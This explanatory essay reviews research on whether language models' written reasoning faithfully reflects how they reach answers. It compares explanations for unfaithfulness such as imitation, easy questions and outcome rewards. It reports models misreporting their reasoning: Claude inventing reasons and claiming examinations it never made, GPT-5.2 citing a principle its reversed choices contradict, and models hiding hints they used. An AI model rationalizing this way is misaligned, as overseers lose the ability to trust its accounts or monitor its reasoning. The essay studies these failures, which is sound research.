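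When Arcuschin and colleagues raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, its rate of unfaithful reasoning rose slightly. With the lower limit, Claude failed to reach a yes or no at least once on 27.1% of the questions, often because it said it lacked information. With the higher limit, this fell to 6.5%, but Claude sometimes made up reasons for an answer where it had earlier said it lacked information.

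Mayne and colleagues tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. A model might predict whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. The observer, another language model, then guesses its verdict on a similar patient. If A₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it, the score is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% removes 9 of the 30 points of error and scores 0.3. Scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 for 18 models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five observers.

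Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanations with ones from unrelated models that had given the same answer. These scored only 0.02 to 0.04 lower, so other models' explanations could provide roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Nisbett and Wilson similarly found that people's accounts of their own choices resembled outsiders' guesses. The remaining tenth is some evidence that a model's explanations draw on information about itself that other models lack.

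### Edited reasoning and answers known in advance

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the model already gave its final answer after two sentences out of ten, it had probably decided before writing the other eight. The researchers pointed out that such reasoning can still be faithful, because a model may settle on an answer and then accurately report why.

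Cox and colleagues, who could often predict a small model's answer before it wrote any reasoning, also tested whether the signal they had found influences the answer. They averaged the model's internal activity just before the reasoning, separately for questions it went on to answer yes and no, and took the difference:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

Then they added a multiple of w to the activity x at every token the model wrote:

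x′ = x + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards answering yes, and a negative one towards no. These pushes flipped answers more often than equally strong pushes in an unrelated direction. In one example, a model that had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi changed its answer and justified the new one with the claim that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model gave true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

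The Messi example resembles the experiment in which people explained why they had picked a photograph they had rejected. But the push continued throughout the reasoning, so it may have changed both the facts the model came up with and the answer it was reasoning toward. The method also rarely flipped a reasoning model's answers.

"Pre-committed" may be too strong a word even for the small models. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a version containing a misleading mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, the questions on which the early predictions were almost perfect. The models already had an answer before they reasoned, but an argument against that answer often changed it.

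Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared a model's internal activity when it answers directly with its activity when it answers after reasoning. Removing features active in both cases from the direct run lowered the probability of the answer much more than removing the same number of other features at random. This is evidence that the reasoning engages some of the features behind the direct answer. However, they tested only questions where the two answers agreed, so some of the shared features may simply represent the answer, and a rationalization would activate those too.

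### Four explanations and their predictions

These tests find unfaithful reasoning but do not show where it comes from. There are at least four candidates:

- **Imitation of polished text.** Models learn to give reasons from people who already knew their conclusions. This is the third link, and Claude's claim to have carried the one could be an example.
- **Easy questions.** A model that can answer at once doesn't need its written reasoning, whatever text it learned from.
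- **Outcome rewards.** Reinforcement learning rewards the right answer and usually ignores the reasoning, so useless text can survive.
- **Training toward presentable answers.** Developers also train models on answers that people prefer, and people may prefer a respectable reason to the real one.

The explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | Models with pretraining only | Harder questions | Effect of reinforcement learning |
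|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of polished text | Already unfaithful | Little change | Improvement, if rewards replace the copied habit |
| Easy questions | Unfaithful when they know the answer at once | More faithful | Worse on questions that become easy |
| Outcome rewards | Mostly faithful | More faithful, because useful steps earn rewards | Worse |
| Presentable answers | Mostly faithful | Little change | Little change, because the harm comes from training on preferred answers |

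### Models before and during post-training

Arcuschin and colleagues found a higher rate of unfaithful pairs in a pretrained Llama than in a version trained to follow instructions. Post-training therefore cannot be the only source of the problem, which counts against outcome rewards and presentable answers as complete explanations. The comparison is rough because the two models come from different releases, Llama 3.1 and 3.3. The result also fits both of the other explanations, since a pretrained model can imitate polished text and a question can be easy for it.

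The Allen Institute published copies of the Olmo 3 models from successive stages of training, so Mayne and colleagues could score the explanations at each stage. Scores stayed level or fell between the end of the main pretraining and the finished base model. They then rose through post-training, in both model sizes and in versions with and without extended reasoning. The highest score, 0.34, came from the larger reasoning model after its last round of reinforcement learning.

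The training stages before post-training included some thinking traces, yet the explanations did not get better. If the main problem were a lack of visible thinking in the training text, one might expect at least a small improvement. But a base model is bad at following a request to explain itself, so its low score may partly reflect clumsy explanations. The rise during post-training may likewise partly reflect a better ability to follow that request.

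The researchers who built Olmo 3 first trained all the models on answers with reasoning, then trained some of them further on ordinary assistant answers. This further training did lower the scores for how useful the explanations were, as the presentable-answers explanation would predict, though the change of format may also have contributed.

That explanation also implies that models would hide influences that look bad. Mayne and colleagues found little sign of this when models predicted people's incomes. Changing a person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their race, sex or age did not. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they weighed the most relevant facts.

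Moral dilemmas give the explanation more support. Their average score was 0.06, compared with 0.43 for predicting diabetes. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 let it continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. The principle can't explain both choices, though it sounds more respectable than a preference for sparing women.

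### Harder questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked when two large reasoning models, R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, settled on an answer. At successive points in the reasoning, they predicted each model's final answer from its internal activity. They also asked a separate model, which could read only the text so far, whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

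On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the answer could be predicted from internal activity long before it appeared in the text. Asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The answer predicted from its internal activity never changed, and confidence in that prediction was over 90% from the start.

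On GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, the two predictions improved at more similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch as the difference between these rates, with 0 meaning the rates were equal.

| Mismatch between internal activity and text | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The easy-questions explanation predicts this. It also predicts the result from Cox and colleagues, whose early predictions were weakest for logical deduction. Imitation alone does not explain why the same model, after the same training, behaves so differently on the two sets. Even so, about half of GPT-OSS's mismatch remained on the hard questions.

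Boppana and colleagues also provide evidence on whether "Wait" reflects real uncertainty. They counted steps in which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. These made up 2.0% of all steps when the internal prediction stayed confident throughout, and 4.5% otherwise. In one case, R1 initially favored an answer based on an old version of the programming language Python, then identified the question as being about Python 3 and changed both its text and its internal prediction. Such steps are therefore partly a sign of real uncertainty, but R1 also wrote some when its internal prediction had stayed confident throughout. They sometimes came after a shift in the internal prediction and sometimes before one.

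The strongest evidence for the easy-questions explanation comes from a hint test with clues of varying difficulty, described in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by the nonprofit evaluator METR. The questions were math problems with hard-to-guess whole-number answers, and the models had failed all ten attempts at each, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue.

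Some of the 131 clues gave the answer directly. Others required reasoning. One was an email containing a puzzle about a donkey that eats three inches of a piece of pasta and leaves eight. According to the email, the target answer was the puzzle's solution plus 4, so a model had to work out 11 and then 15. METR examined 21,272 answers in which the clue was too hard to use without written reasoning. Only three of them plausibly left out both the steps and any mention of the clue.

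That result depends on a generous definition of faithfulness. METR gives the example of a model that says it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, later adds 7, and answers 23. This reasoning counts as faithful because it includes the steps from the clue, even though the model made up the dream. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue itself, the models were not reliably faithful, even with hard clues. METR also used an unusual prompt to get the models to use the clues at all, which may have made them mention the clues more often. METR therefore found that models write down the steps they need, but they may still misreport where those steps came from.

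Chen and colleagues had found the opposite, with models mentioning hints less often on GPQA than on the easier MMLU. The two results are compatible because METR varied the difficulty of the clue, which determines whether a model has to write anything down to use it. A hint like "the answer is A" is just as easy to use on a hard question as on an easy one.

Other evidence suggests that the easy-questions explanation covers only part of the problem. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning when they already strongly favored it, but that unfaithful reasoning was more common when the initial preference was weak. *FaithCoT-Bench* reports a similar pattern. Two experts labeled more than a thousand pieces of reasoning and judged 23% of those with a correct answer unfaithful, compared with 52% of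 those with a wrong one. The experts saw only the text, so they may have labeled some muddled but faithful reasoning as unfaithful.

A model can answer an easy question without written reasoning, but that doesn't explain why any reasoning it writes would be false. If it can already name Paris as the capital of France, a sentence of supporting reasoning is unnecessary but can still be accurate. A model is more likely to invent reasons when it favours an answer without good grounds, as in many of Arcuschin and colleagues' reversed questions.

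### Before and after reinforcement learning

Reasoning models mostly do better than other models on these tests, though they should do worse if outcome rewards were the main cause. Chua and Evans found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) that reasoning models mention cues in the prompt much more often than non-reasoning models do. They suggest that rewards based on fixed rules encourage faithfulness. This is plausible, because a program that checks only the answer doesn't reward a model for making its reasoning look good.

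R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are fairly comparable because they share a pretrained model. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, R1 scored 32.8 percentage points higher than V3 on prompts that contained unethically obtained information. The score also rises when a model writes down more of what matters to the task, so some of the gap may come from R1's longer reasoning.

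Arcuschin and colleagues found the same difference in proofs. They gave six models problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition, and looked for correct answers that rested on a plainly illogical step. In all three pairs of models, the reasoning model took fewer such shortcuts than its non-reasoning counterpart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking tried one example for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger n as well, though its answer contained no such examination. The phrase is typical of finished proofs, where it usually stands for work the author did and left out, so the case fits the imitation explanation well. But nobody traced where Claude learned to write it.

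Studies that follow a single model through reinforcement learning are less favorable. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made a model mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that the faithfulness of models that handle images and text generally fell during reinforcement learning. The chess model trained on single best moves and the maze model trained on random walls also wrote worse reasoning as their answers improved.

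Some of this disagreement arises because studies measure different things. A model can mention more of its influences while its answer depends less on its written reasoning. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), a study of models that rate image quality, summarizes earlier findings that post-training weakens the link between reasoning and answer, and that models trained to reason are less likely to follow a corrupted step. The second finding may reflect an improvement, because a model that notices a planted mistake should ignore it.

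Outcome rewards seem to allow useless reasoning more than they cause it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how much the answer depends on the reasoning and whether an outside checker could reach the answer from it. Rewarding answers alone did not ensure either. But after supervised training on a small set of high-quality reasoning traces, both measures rose substantially, and they kept rising during reinforcement learning. So the effect of the same kind of reward depended on the text the model had learned from beforehand.

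### The effect of training text

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested that dependence with matched models. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.2 3B on 43,500 math problems. Some copies learned from long reasoning traces and others only from the final solutions to the same problems. All the copies then went through reinforcement learning with poor feedback, such as only eight problems or answer keys that were mostly wrong.

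A language model judged that the reasoning supported the answer more often in the copies trained on traces, and these copies also improved more on new problems. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the second and third links together, because one group's training data showed the process and the other's showed only the finished product.

However, it falls short of a test of faithfulness. Rahman and colleagues call reasoning faithful if it logically supports the answer, but a good rationalization does that too. The traces also contained about a billion tokens, nearly four times as many as the solutions, and a model that has learned to write only a solution gives the judge less reasoning to assess.

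Another part of the experiment is evidence against imitation. Rahman and colleagues trained some copies on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, of the kind used in pretraining, before fine-tuning them. The copies that trained on this text and then on traces had the highest rate of well-supported answers. They should have written worse reasoning if such text mainly taught models to rationalize. However, the extra mathematics probably made them better at solving the problems, which could have hidden a smaller harmful effect on their explanations.

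Researchers can also work backwards from a model's answer to the documents that influenced it. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues estimated how much each document in a sample of 2.5 billion pretraining tokens had contributed to the answers of two models. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple math problems, they usually did not, but they often demonstrated a method, for instance with a formula or code. The same documents also tended to influence the answers to many problems of one type.

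The models had therefore learned procedures from text that shows how to do something, and much of that text is polished. A worked textbook example leaves out the author's false starts but still contains steps a model can use. The study did not test whether the models' written reasoning was faithful, so it can't show whether they learned to rationalize from the same documents.

None of the studies described here pretrained matched models on edited and unedited versions of the same records and then measured how faithful their reasoning was. Peng and colleagues came close in one respect by training models on reasoning written with the answer in view, but they measured only how well the models answered. Without such an experiment, the case for imitation rests on results that other explanations also fit.

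The experiment could be fairly small. Gandhi and colleagues used 8.3 million tokens of additional text, or roughly 700 hours of speech, to change how well Llama learned to solve puzzles. Researchers could continue pretraining one copy of a model on official records of that length and another on word-for-word transcripts of the same sittings, then ask both copies the reversed questions before any post-training. If polishing teaches models to rationalize, the copy trained on official records should contradict itself more often. The difference would probably be small, because both copies would already have learned from trillions of tokens of other people's finished writing.
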